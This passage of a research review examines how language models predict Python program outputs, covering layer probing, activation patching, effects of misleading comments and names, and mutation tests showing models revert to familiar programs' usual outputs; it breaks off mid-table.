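The calls themselves may be less of a problem than the operations inside them. In the family of programs that pass a value unchanged through functions, containers or methods, the Resolved share falls only from 77.5% at one level to 63.4% at three. The nested-call programs usually change the value at every level. One starts from 2, the innermost function subtracts 1 because 2 is not above 3, and each of the two outer functions adds 1, which gives 3. The model has to finish each operation before it can do the next, and find the right function body each time. Programs like this one, where a condition in each function determines what it returns, had the worst results, at 10.8% Resolved.

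With three nested calls, the model is right less often than random guessing would be. Only 2.5% of the programs are Resolved, and among the programs where no layer passes both tests, 4.0% of the answers are right. This suggests that many of the errors are systematic. The model might, for instance, skip one of the operations and so consistently give a neighbouring digit, though answers that aren't digits would also lower the score. Knowing which wrong digits the model gave would help distinguish faulty simulation from guessing, but the study doesn't report them.

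### The same loop, written out

The loop family and the written-out family contain matching programs that do the same updates and have the same answer. This is one of the loops, with its names changed:

```
def run(n, first, second):
    p = first
    q = second
    for k in range(n):
        p, q = q, p + 1
    return p
answer = run(4, 3, 4)
```

And this is its counterpart:

```
def run():
    p = 3
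    q = 4
    p, q = q, p + 1
    p, q = q, p + 1
    p, q = q, p + 1
    p, q = q, p + 1
    return p
answer = run()
```

In both, the pair (p, q) goes from (3, 4) to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so the answer is 5.

The probe first finds the answer at about the same depth in both forms, roughly one layer later when the loop is written out. But the written-out programs are Unresolved more often (34.9% versus 23.8%).

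Almost all of this difference comes from programs like the pair above, which update two variables at once. Among these, 23.5% of the loops are Unresolved, compared with 53.6% of the written-out versions. The families also contain loops that add up numbers and loops that count items. All three kinds are equally common, so the gap between loops and written-out versions must average only about 2 percentage points across the other two.

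The researchers compared 107 matching two-variable pairs, each a loop and its written-out version. Inside the model, the two forms look much alike up to layer 21. After that, the right digit's score rises more in the loop, by 2.76 points at layer 26, and the MLPs account for the increase. To test this, the researchers took 70 pairs in which the model got the written-out version wrong and copied MLP outputs from the loop into the written-out version.

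| What they copied into the written-out program | Share of the score gap closed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs at layers 25 and 26, from the matching loop | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| MLP output at layer 26, from the matching loop | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Attention output at layer 26, from the matching loop | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| MLP output at layer 26, from an unrelated program | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

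The 82.6% measures how far the right digit's score rises towards its score in the loop. Another digit can still score higher, and in 57 of the 70 programs the answer stayed wrong. The right comparison for the unrelated program's result is the 59.8%, since the researchers copied only layer 26 from that program. About half of the single-layer effect therefore doesn't depend on copying from the matching loop.

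The other half may also be weak evidence about loops. The matching loop has the same answer as the written-out program, so copying the output of the late MLP neurons that promote particular answers (section 3) could simply transfer that answer. Copying from a different loop that also returns 5 would help show whether anything besides the answer is transferred.

### Does this count against stepwise simulation?

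A model that executed the steps would not necessarily do equally well on both forms. The steps are the same, but the two forms require different computations from a transformer, even one that works through the updates in order.

In the written-out version, the starting values come before the updates. A network could compute (4, 4) at the first update, (4, 5) at the second and so on, and have the final pair ready when it reaches "return p". The small transformer that Wu and colleagues trained passed values from line to line in a similar way. In the loop version, the starting values appear only in the last line, after the loop's body, so the network can't compute any actual states while it reads the body. Simulation from line to line should therefore be easier in the written-out version. Pairwise combination should also be easier there, because each update has its own place in the text.

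The loop also helps by stating the number of passes as a digit, while the written-out version requires the model to count identical lines. With that number, the model could take a shortcut in the program above, because after an even number of passes n, p equals its starting value plus n/2. Four passes, for example, turn 3 into 5. All the numbers in the loop version also appear right before the question, where the model can easily retrieve them at the last token.

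The Resolved shares for different numbers of passes help to narrow things down:

| Passes | Loop | Written out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| 3 | 45.1% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 24.9% | 11.8% |

With two passes, the model does better on the written-out form, whose two updates take up no more lines than the loop's header and body. It does worse on the written-out form only once that form is longer and has more repeated lines. If the model did better on loops mainly because they are more common in its training data, we would expect the loop to have an advantage with two passes as well. Training frequency could still matter, because programmers often write two similar lines in a row but rarely four identical ones.

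The crossover and the large effect for two-variable programs fit best with trouble telling apart or counting lines that look the same, but length could also explain them. One could separate these explanations by adding irrelevant lines to the loop until both versions are equally long, or by giving each written-out line a different constant.

The comparison gives some evidence that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B isn't good at updating the state line by line as it reads, since the written-out form would favour that. It gives little evidence about whether the model works through the updates in successive layers at the last token, and it doesn't distinguish a shortcut that uses the number of passes from a surface heuristic.

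### The values in between

A direct test would probe for the pairs (4, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 5) inside the model, at the written-out lines as well as at the last token. *From Brewing to Resolution* probes only for the final 5 and only at the last token. In this example, q is also 5 after two passes, so a probe that finds a 5 in a middle layer could have found an intermediate value. Layers in which another digit replaces an early 5 might even reflect a simulation in progress, though the paper's definitions would count them as losing a right answer.

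No study seems to track a variable's value inside a pretrained model after every pass of a Python loop. The closest is Tang and colleagues' work on boxes. Besides probing the last token, they trained probes on the phrases that describe each change, such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", because a model that updated the boxes as it read could store the new contents there. These probes could not recover those contents.

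This is evidence against models updating state line by line when they read English descriptions, but the result may not carry over to loops, because the texts about boxes name every object. The line "p, q = q, p + 1" doesn't give the values of p or q. A model that only collected what the text states would find a 3, a 4 and several 1s, and would still have to compute the updates.

### Choosing a branch

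Programs with branches were the second-easiest family in the study of code. The simplest have one condition, such as a function that returns 7 if its input is at least 42 and 3 otherwise. The Resolved share fell from 76.1% with one level of branching to 45.5% with three. The Misresolved share, where the later layers settle on a wrong digit, rose from 7.7% to 13.1%, as one would expect if the model sometimes follows the wrong branch.

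The kind of condition mattered too. When it was a true-or-false flag, 18.5% of programs were Misresolved, compared with 6.5% for numerical comparisons and 6.0% for tests of whether an item is in a list. The researchers interpret this as a specific difficulty with evaluating Boolean values. But their printed example also requires the model to update variables, which may be the real difficulty. The program checks three flags in turn, flips the next flag whenever one of the first two checks succeeds, and counts the successes.

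The repairs worked comparatively well on branches. Blending in an earlier activation corrected 52.2% of the Overprocessed answers and 38% of the Unresolved ones, and all the Resolved programs in the second experiment stayed correct. But the simplest programs have only two possible answers, so any intervention that changes a wrong answer is likely to make it right. A high repair rate therefore means less here than it would for arithmetic.

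None of this shows whether the model evaluates the condition and then uses the result. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) tested this in *Test, then Route*, although their prompts use rules in ordinary language rather than code. In one prompt, the rule is to output "dog" if a number is greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise, followed by eight examples and then a new number.

Their method uses a second rule with the two words swapped, so the model must output "cat" for numbers above 5 and "dog" for the rest. Suppose the original prompt has the standard rule and the number 8, so its answer is "dog". The researchers copy in the last token's activation from a prompt with the swapped rule and the number 3, whose answer is also "dog". If the activation carries the answer, the patched model should still output "dog". If it carries the fact that the condition is false, the model should apply the original prompt's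 rule and output "cat".

In Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, patching at layers 20 to 22 changed the answer to "cat" in 97% to 100% of cases, but patching from layer 23 onwards never did. The complementary test copied from a prompt with the swapped rule and a number above 5, where the condition is true and the answer is "cat". This left the answer unchanged at layers 20 to 22 and changed it 99% of the time from layer 23. The last token therefore carries whether the condition holds at layers 20 to 22, and the word to output from layer 23.

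This is strong causal evidence, because in the main test neither prompt produces "cat" on its own. The model must have combined a truth value from one prompt with the rule from the other. Thavarasa and Sukumar tested three models in six languages, and 17 of the 18 combinations met criteria they had set in advance, while the other narrowly missed. Patching an activation from an unrelated prompt with the same answer changed the output only about 4% of the time.

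Patching at the number's position had the strongest effect at layers 14 and 15, and no effect by layer 20. So Gemma-3-4B seems to compare the number with 5 at that position, then move the resulting truth value to the last token.

The step from the truth value to the answer was harder to isolate. The researchers trained a small set of directions in the residual stream that swapped "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly, but the same directions had almost no effect on another pair, "fox" and "owl". They found components tied to particular words, but no reusable component for choosing between two outcomes. A reusable one might still exist outside the layers and small subspaces they searched.

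Executing a program requires evaluating a condition before acting on it, and here a pretrained model does this within a single forward pass. But each rule has one condition and two ready-made answers, and the model sees eight solved examples before the question. In a program, a branch often contains further instructions, and a loop requires the model to evaluate the condition again with a new value on every iteration. The same test would be easy to run on simple Python functions, since swapping "return 7" and "return 3" produces the same set of prompts.

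### Writing "break" and "continue"

In Python, the keyword "break" ends a loop and "continue" skips to its next pass. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation* studies how Gemma-2 2B predicts these keywords when it writes code. The researchers ranked attention heads by how much each directly adds to the keyword's score, then patched the top five together.

For "break", this restored 25.4% of the difference in scores between the original and altered prompts (95% confidence interval: 15.3% to 34.1%). For "continue", the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the small shift observed came from a change in the score of "break". The model apparently chooses the two keywords in different ways, even though they go in the same places in a program.

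These results concern predicting the next keyword, which a model can often do from the surrounding code without determining on which pass the loop will stop. To predict the output of a loop that contains "break", it has to determine when the exit condition first becomes true. *From Brewing to Resolution* doesn't cover this either, as none of the loop forms it describes ends early.

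## Do models follow the code or its names, comments and layout?

A Python interpreter ignores comments and treats variable names as arbitrary labels. Renaming a variable, adding a false comment or rewriting a loop in an equivalent form doesn't change a program's output. A model that works out the output from the code should therefore give the same answer after any of these edits. For example, the mutated worked program prints 3, with or without the added comment "Collatz procedure, always ends at 1". If a model answered 3 without the comment and 1 with it, its second answer would have come from the comment.

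A general drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because meaning-preserving changes can make a program harder to execute, for instance by making it longer or its names harder to tell apart. Renaming also makes code harder for people to understand. Two programs with the same steps can also require different computations from a transformer, as with the loops and their written-out versions in the previous section. The cleanest experiments therefore keep length and structure fixed and check whether the wrong answers match those the misleading text suggests.

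### "Even" and "odd"

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, did this with 45 short Python functions, each in three versions. In the aligned version, the names and comments fit the code. The other two versions create a conflict by changing either the description or the code in one or two places. A simple function of this kind would be:

```
# Return whether n is even
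def compute(n):
    return n % 2 == 0
print(compute(4))
```

Changing "even" to "odd" leaves the output at True, but the comment now suggests False. Changing the 0 to a 1 instead makes the output False, while the comment still suggests True. The researchers chose edits that keep all three versions the same length in tokens.

Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to give the output directly. These are the shares they got right:

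| Model | Aligned | Description changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

Accuracy fell by 39.7 percentage points on average. Changing the code changes what it does, so only the versions with a changed description test a meaning-preserving change. On those versions, accuracy fell by 36.7 points on average. Their code was exactly the same as in the aligned version, so the description must have caused the drop.

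Many of the wrong answers matched the misleading description. These matching answers made up as much as 49% of a model's answers and often outnumbered the correct ones. However, if a function can return only True or False, every wrong answer matches the description, so a match adds little evidence that the model followed it. Comparing results with the aligned version gives better evidence because the correct answer is the same in both versions.

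The size of the drop partly reflects how Abdelsalam and colleagues chose the functions. They kept a pair of versions only if at least one of the four models got the aligned version right and then gave the misleading answer to the conflicting one. Across the 45 functions and four models, changing the description reduced right answers from 146 to 80. The selection rule alone guarantees at least 45 right answers turn wrong. The experiment shows that a one-word change in a comment or name can override the code, but not how often this would happen in functions that weren't selected for this effect.

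### From the comment to the answer

Abdelsalam and colleagues patched the residual stream between versions, one layer and one token at a time, to see where the edit takes effect. An effect of 1 means the output shifts completely to that of the other version. Qwen2.5 has 28 layers and the other models have 32.

| Where they patched | Layer with the strongest effect (median) | Strength of the effect (median) |
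|---|---|---|
| The edited word or number | About 2 | 1.01 |
| A few tokens in between | 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
| The last token | 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

The early and late peaks are unsurprising. At layer 2, the activation at the edited word still mostly represents that word, so replacing it is much like editing the prompt. Near the end of the network, the activation at the last token largely represents the answer, so replacing it inserts the other answer.

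The tokens in between are more informative. Abdelsalam and colleagues counted the tokens where patching had an effect of at least 0.3, and found at most one in half of the runs. In one example from Qwen2.5, changing "even" to "odd" in the comment had an effect first at the word "odd", then at the 0 in the code's parity test, and finally at the last token.

If the input comes after the function, as in the snippet above, the activation at the 0 can't contain the answer, because the model hasn't processed the input. It might contain a distorted version of the test, such as "n is odd", which the model later applies to the input. The comment would then change how the model interprets the code, rather than supply a guess at the end.

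One could check this by copying that activation from the "odd" prompt with input 4 into the "even" prompt with input 5. A model that follows the comment should normally answer False to both prompts. If the activation represents "n is odd", the answer should change to True.

The patching experiments don't show which attention heads or MLPs carry the information, or how the model weighs the description against the code. The same pattern appears for edits to the code and edits to the description, so any important difference between two prompts may produce it. The experiments also don't show whether the model had worked out the right answer from the code before the description overrode it.

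### Neutral names and false comments

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested more kinds of edit on 17 models from 2024 and early 2025. They used the 800 CRUXEval functions and 479 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark based on people's solutions to programming contests. The table shows the average percentage-point change in accuracy when the models answered directly.

| Edit | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
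|---|---|---|
| Neutral names for functions and variables | −2.4 | −8.2 |
| Conditions in a roundabout form | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Added code that has no effect | −8.0 | −3.9 |
| All three of these edits | −13.2 | −15.5 |
| False comments about what the code does | −12.0 | −16.0 |
| False messages in print statements | −12.3 | −15.0 |
| A comment that hints at a wrong output | −7.1 | −17.8 |

Strictly speaking, the added print statements change what the program prints, but the models only had to give the function's return value.

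Rewriting conditions in a roundabout way reduced accuracy very little. Such an edit might change "x % 2 == 1" to "not (x % 2 != 1)", which means the same. If direct answers depended mainly on familiar wording, these edits would probably have reduced accuracy more. The added code, which included branches that can never run and functions that the program never calls, also reduced accuracy. But it gives the model more text to sort through, so the losses do not necessarily come from a surface heuristic.

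Renaming lowered scores more on LiveCodeBench, where function names often describe the task, than on CRUXEval, where every function is called f. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 16.8 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.7 on CRUXEval. A descriptive name may help a model work out what the code does, or recognise a contest problem whose usual answers it remembers.

Even so, most of the correct answers didn't depend on the names. With all the names neutral, GPT-4o still got about 69% of CRUXEval outputs right, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 57% right on LiveCodeBench. The models can evidently predict many outputs without descriptive text, but false comments lowered accuracy more than neutral names did on both benchmarks.

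### When the model writes out its reasoning

Written reasoning reduces these effects. Lam and colleagues also asked the 17 models to reason step by step before answering. The final version of *CodeCrash* reports that the models lost an average of 23.2% of their original accuracy when they answered directly and 13.8% when they reasoned first. The average covers the combined structural edits and the three kinds of false text, with the most weight on the structural edits.

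The benefit was largest for false hints about the output, where the loss fell from 19.7% to 6.2%. For false print statements it fell only from 23.6% to 19.6%. Lam and colleagues found that models often treated these messages as part of the program's logic in their reasoning.

They also tested three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which are trained to reason at length before they answer. All three lost less than 2 points when the three structural edits were combined. With false hints, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost at most 2.3 points, but used about two to three times as many reasoning tokens on average. On LiveCodeBench, the same hints lowered o3-mini's score by 19.6 points at its low reasoning setting and 28.4 at its high one, so more reasoning didn't protect it.

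QwQ-32B wrote more than 32,000 tokens on 4 of the 479 LiveCodeBench problems. In the failure that Lam and colleagues analysed in detail, the model first worked out the right output, but a hint in a comment contradicted it, and the model repeated the calculation until its reasoning broke down. The failure came from giving the comment too much weight, not from an inability to execute the program.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, compared four kinds of new names, and required the models to reason step by step. They tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on programs with many possible paths, 37 from a benchmark of Python classes called ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. These are the average losses across the four models, calculated from their scores:

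| New names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, such as "var1" | 3.7 points | 7.0 points |
| Strings that look almost alike | 9.3 points | 14.1 points |
| Terms from another field, such as "adrenaline_fd" | 1.8 points | 9.4 points |
| Misleading, such as "compute_max" for a sum | 4.0 points | 3.2 points |

Le and colleagues conclude that familiar names help models retrieve memorised outputs. That can't explain the differences between the rows, because all four kinds of renaming remove the original names. Names that look almost alike probably hurt performance the most because they make it harder to match each variable with its value, as they would for a person tracing the program on paper.

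On LiveCodeBench, misleading names hurt performance least, the opposite of what one would expect if these models had taken their answers from the names. The samples are small, though. One ClassEval program accounts for 2.7 points, so the smaller differences on that benchmark mean little.

Results can differ for other models and tasks. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites experiments in which misleading names did more harm than random strings. The models tested were related to CodeBERT, an early code model that doesn't write out reasoning. In the paper's own case study, Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent model, kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. This doesn't show that such names would make it predict the wrong output.

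### Loops and branches in another form

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 from the end of 2025, using five kinds of edits that preserve a program's meaning. They gave variables random names, reversed comparisons so that "n % 2 == 0" became "0 == n % 2", swapped the two branches of a condition, turned "for" loops into "while" loops, and partially unrolled loops by moving the last one or two passes into separate lines after the loop.

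The prompt asked for an answer and an explanation but didn't ensure that the explanation came first, so the scores don't clearly separate direct answers from answers reached through written reasoning. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to predict the largest product that a program could make from −4, −5 and −4. It answered 80 instead of 20, and only then calculated that the product of all three numbers is −80.

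These are the LiveCodeBench results for three of the models:

| Edit | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| Random names | 76.6% | 98.5% | 68.1% |
| Reversed comparisons | 58.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% |
| Swapped branches | 50.7% | 78.3% | 71.4% |
| "For" loops turned into "while" loops | 49.1% | 72.4% | 55.3% |
| Partial unrolling | 18.4% | 29.0% | 29.6% |

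Unrolling loops led to the lowest scores, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models depend heavily on a program's form. The scores may greatly overstate this dependence. Each score is the share of distinct programs for which a model got an edited version right, and programs that can't be unrolled because they have no suitable loop may count as failures.

This would explain why all nine models kept a similar share of their original score after unrolling, between 24% and 33% on both LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval. If unrolling mainly made programs harder to understand, strong models would probably keep a larger share than weak ones. The same problem could affect the scores for swapped branches and for the other loop edit, since not every program has two branches to swap or a "for" loop.

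The renaming results may be biased in the other direction. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska created up to two edited versions of each program, so a model may have had two chances to get it right. This could be why eight of the nine models did better on LiveCodeBench with random names than with the original ones.

Gemini 3 is the exception, falling from 100.0% to 68.1% with random names. A shortage of suitable programs can't explain the drop, because GPT-5.2 got 98.5% right under the same edit, so nearly every program must have had a renamed version. The random names may have confused Gemini 3, or its runs may have failed for another reason, such as the five-minute time limit. GPT-5.2's result shows that random names don't always hurt a strong model, although Orvalho and Kwiatkowska warn that both models may have seen LiveCodeBench in training.

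Experts also read the explanations for every correct answer on the unedited LiveCodeBench programs. They judged the reasoning flawed in 0.2% of cases for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, 10.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 55.1% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. This suggests that the weaker models often guess. But a flawed explanation given after the answer doesn't prove that the answer was a guess, because models can describe their own calculations wrongly, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when adding 36 and 59.

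### When does it make sense to trust a name?

Abdelsalam and colleagues acknowledge that names and comments usually agree with the code when developers maintain it well. A model that can't calculate every output reliably should therefore treat them as evidence about what the code does.

Suppose that a function can return only True or False, that its name suggests the right output 99% of the time, and that a model's own calculation is right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the two can disagree in two ways:

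only the name is right: 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099

only the calculation is right: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009

When the name and the model's own calculation disagree, the name is right about 92% of the time, so the model should follow the name. It would then fail every test in which researchers had deliberately made the name misleading. On these assumptions, the model should follow its own calculation only if that calculation is right more than 99% of the time.

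This is a good defence of a model that has to answer at once and can't fully work through the code, but it is less convincing when the prompt says the comments are unreliable. Lam and colleagues told three models to ignore comments and anything else that wasn't code. When DeepSeek-V3 answered LiveCodeBench questions without written reasoning, false comments had reduced its accuracy from 67.8% to 39.7%, and the instruction raised it only to 41.8%. The other two models improved even less. A model that weighed the evidence sensibly should have adjusted much more. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned in writing, the instruction raised its accuracy from 70.2% to 82.1%, compared with 92.1% without false comments.

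Testing whether a false comment overrides a sound calculation also requires a version with no helpful or misleading text. For example, a model might be right 85% of the time with a true comment and 40% with a false one. If it is right 80% of the time without a comment, it can usually execute the code, and the false comment overrides its calculation. If it is right only 45% of the time without one, it was relying on the comment even when it answered correctly. None of Abdelsalam and colleagues' three versions is neutral, so their results fit both explanations. The CodeCrash results fit the override explanation better, since neutral names reduced accuracy much less than false comments did.

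Whether relying on names is a mistake also depends on the task. A summary should explain what the code is for, and names are often the best evidence of that. Le and colleagues asked GPT-4o to summarise Python classes, and its score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 when they obscured the names. In one case, it recognised a Minesweeper game from the original names, but once they were obscured, it could only describe updates to a grid.

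Unit tests, which check whether a function returns the expected results, are a less clear case. Abdelsalam and colleagues had their four models write such tests, and counted a test as correct if the code passed it. Conflicts between description and code lowered the share of correct tests by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points. But if a comment describes a check for even numbers and the code checks for odd ones, the developer may have made a mistake in the code. A test based on the comment would then fail and reveal the bug, while a test based on the code would hide it. By contrast, the code alone determines what a program prints.

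## Do models recall the usual output of familiar programs?

A model may recognise a familiar program even when its names are neutral. For example, it may identify bubble sort from the nested loops and then sort the list without following the code. Its answer will be right as long as the program is an ordinary bubble sort.

Recall can take several forms. The model may have been trained on the same program with the same input and reproduce the output. It may recall what the program does and compute the result for a new input. Or it may recall only how a certain line usually reads. Mutation can expose all three, because a small edit changes the correct output but leaves the program looking almost the same. A model that relies on recall should then give the original program's output.

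### Familiar programs and random ones

*Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2025) measured reversion in ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025, using three sets of Python programs that should differ in familiarity.

The first set has 112 common list functions, such as merging two lists or finding an item. GPT-4o suggested 100 of them, and the researchers added ten sorting and two search algorithms. GPT-4o then wrote the code and three test inputs for each function.

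For the second set, the researchers designed a small language for processing lists, with operations such as removing the first item or choosing between two lists. They sampled programs from it at random and translated them into Python, keeping 100 programs of 4 to 24 lines. The programs have no purpose, and the names in them are labels like f1 and a2. The language allows so many programs that a model is unlikely to have seen any of these 100 in training.

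The third set consists of solutions that people submitted to contests on LeetCode, a website for practising programming. It has 184 problems from May to August 2023 and 190 from August 2024 to January 2025.

The researchers then borrowed mutation testing from software engineering, where engineers put small faults into a program to check whether its tests detect them. An edit could turn a + b into a − b, a < b into a <= b, "and" into "or", "continue" into "break", or 1 into 0. For each program and input, Yang and colleagues made a separate mutant with each possible edit and discarded those that crashed or gave the same output as the original. From the rest, they kept the mutant whose run covered the set of lines most similar to the original's, breaking ties at random. This avoids mutants that are much easier than the original, such as one that returns on its second line because the edit made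 a condition always true. If no mutant remained, they dropped the original too.

This is one of the mutated list functions:

```
def slice(lst, start, end):
    result = []
    for i in range(len(lst)):
        if i > start and i < end:
            result.append(lst[i])
    return result
```

The original has "i >= start". Given the list [10, 20, 30, 40, 50], start 2 and end 5, it returns [30, 40, 50], because Python counts positions from 0, so position 2 holds 30. The mutant skips position 2 and returns [40, 50]. A model that answers [30, 40, 50] for the mutant has reverted to the original's output.

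The prompt instructed the models to execute the program exactly as written, even if it was incorrect, so correcting an apparent bug would have gone against the instructions. All ten models reasoned in writing before they answered. Seven were ordinary models, which received an example of step-by-step execution, and three were reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini).

### How often the models reverted

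The table shows accuracy on the original and mutated programs, and how often the models gave the original's output for a mutant.

| Model | Common functions: original | Mutated | Reversion | Sampled programs: original | Mutated | Reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% | 85.7% | 87.2% | 0.8% |
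| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% | 0.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 100.0% | 95.7% | 3.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-Coder 33B, the oldest model in the table, got most of the mutated common functions wrong. On the sampled programs, mutation changed each model's accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points. The edits therefore don't generally make programs harder to execute, but they seem to lower accuracy when the original was familiar.

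Reversion is stronger evidence of recall than the drop in accuracy. Accuracy could fall because the mutants take more steps or produce awkward values, but then the wrong answers should vary, whereas a model that recalls the usual output would give that particular wrong answer. DeepSeek-Coder 33B got 62.7% of the mutated common functions wrong and reverted on 54.0%, so most of its errors were reversions. For the seven ordinary models, reversion makes up roughly 70% to 98% of the errors on these functions. These shares are approximate because the reversion figures exclude problems with a Boolean output, where every wrong answer would count as a reversion. On the mutated sampled programs, the share is never above 14%.

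GPT-4o wrote the test inputs for this study, so a model that reverts on the slice function probably hasn't memorised that this particular call returns [30, 40, 50]. It has to work out which items an ordinary slice would return. The model seems to misidentify the program using a surface heuristic, then compute what the wrong program would output. It could do this computation by stepwise simulation or with a shortcut algorithm.

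### Could it be a slip?

A model might give the original program's output without having recognised the function. It could misread the changed operator, taking ">" for ">=", and execute the rest of the code correctly.

If such slips were random, they should happen about equally in both directions, with models also reading ">=" as ">" in the original and giving the mutant's output. On the sampled programs, DeepSeek-Coder 33B did slip about equally, giving the mutant's output for 7.0% of the originals and the original's output for 7.6% of the mutants. On the common functions, the figures were 2.3% and 54.0%, a difference that random slips can't explain.

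A model could still consistently mistake an unusual operator for the usual one because it recalls how the line normally reads, and this would also lead to reversion. Yang and colleagues' results for programs of different lengths make this less likely to be the whole explanation. On common functions of around 15 lines, DeepSeek-Coder 33B's accuracy was 80 points lower on the mutants than on the originals, and its reversion rate was 77%. A long mutant still has only one changed operator, so models shouldn't misread it much more often than they would in a short one. They may instead rely on what they know about the function when its code takes longer to trace. But the longer functions may also include the best-known algorithms, which would increase reversion for a different reason.

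In an example from *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 read the decisive line of a program correctly but then misapplied it. The function, correct_bracketing, is meant to check whether every bracket in a string has a partner, but a faulty first line makes it return False if the string contains ")" at all. It therefore returns False for "()". Reasoning in writing, GPT-4 noted that the string contained ")", but then claimed that the condition didn't apply because the ")" came after the "(". A proper bracket checker would consider the order of the brackets, but this line ignores it. GPT-4 seems to have misdescribed the code to fit the function's purpose.

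### The same algorithms without their names

GPT-4 may have inferred the purpose of correct_bracketing from its name. The common functions in Yang and colleagues' study have the same weakness, because a mutant of "slice" is still called "slice", which is misleading. The sampled programs don't have descriptive names, so the difference between the two sets might come partly from the names rather than from the code.

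La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, removed the names. They took five classic algorithms in the form that is most common on GitHub, and paired each with a variant of the same length and computational complexity:

| Classic algorithm | Variant |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci sequence | Padovan sequence, which has a different return condition |
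| Bubble sort, ascending | Bubble sort, descending |
| Sum of the numbers from 1 to n | Even numbers added, odd numbers subtracted |
| Test whether n is prime | Test whether n + 1 is prime |
| Sum of a Collatz sequence | Sum of only its even numbers |

For example, when n = 4, the third algorithm gives 10 and its variant gives 2. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were accurate on the classic algorithms but much less so on the variants, although they were prompted to reason step by step. So a model can recognise a familiar algorithm from its code alone.

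La Malfa and colleagues measured accuracy, not how often models gave the familiar program's usual output, and some of their variants may be harder than the originals. Testing n + 1 takes an extra addition, and picking out the even numbers takes an extra check. The descending sort is the fairest test, since it needs the same steps with one comparison reversed. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the paired design to five standard sorting algorithms, again with neutral names.

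Sorting tests also gave more direct signs that a model was skipping the code. La Malfa and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo eight sorting routines and lists of 10 to 40 numbers. On the longest lists, it was accurate but wrote considerably less text than on shorter ones, because it had stopped tracing the routine and just wrote out the sorted list. Its accuracy also depended only weakly on how many operations the routine performs, which is hard to explain if it was executing them.

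Recalling the usual output of an ordinary sorting routine is a sensible way to save work. A model that has established from the code that the routine sorts is using a shortcut algorithm, while one that has only noticed that the code looks like a sort is using a surface heuristic. We can tell the two apart only by changing the code. The drop in accuracy on the variants suggests that the models often didn't check what the code did.

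### Letting the model choose

Yang and colleagues also gave the models both versions of each program with the same input. They asked each model to choose the program it was more confident about and predict that program's output. The prompt didn't mention mutations, and every pair appeared in both orders.

With the common functions, the models chose the original 79.0% to 98.9% of the time. With the sampled programs, they chose it 46.6% to 55.8% of the time, which is about chance. This supports the idea that the edits make familiar programs stranger but don't make random programs any stranger.

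The prompt may have encouraged some models to prefer familiar code. For six of the ten, it included a worked example whose answer is the program that looks more like the standard way of capitalising a word. But the prompt for GPT-4o and the three reasoning models didn't include the example, and they still chose the original common function at least 95% of the time.

o3-mini chose the original 97.4% of the time, although it was almost perfect on both versions when it saw them separately. A model can evidently recognise which version is more usual without relying on this for its answer. A preference for originals is therefore good evidence of familiarity and poor evidence of recall.

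Most ordinary models often reverted when they chose a mutated common function. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B got only 40.0% of these answers right, but it chose the mutant so rarely that the figure is based on about 20 answers. Because the prompt contained both programs, the model could also have mixed them up and executed the wrong one correctly.

### Solutions from before and after the training cutoff

Memorised programs are a particular worry with public benchmarks because of contamination, which means that the problems and their answers may be in a model's training data. In the LeetCode set, the inputs come from the problems' public test cases, so a model could have seen the exact output as well as the program. A common precaution is to test models only on problems published after their knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. Yang and colleagues' two LeetCode periods let us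 compare this precaution with mutation. The first number in each cell is for the 2023 solutions and the second is for the later ones.

| Model | Original | Mutated | Reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
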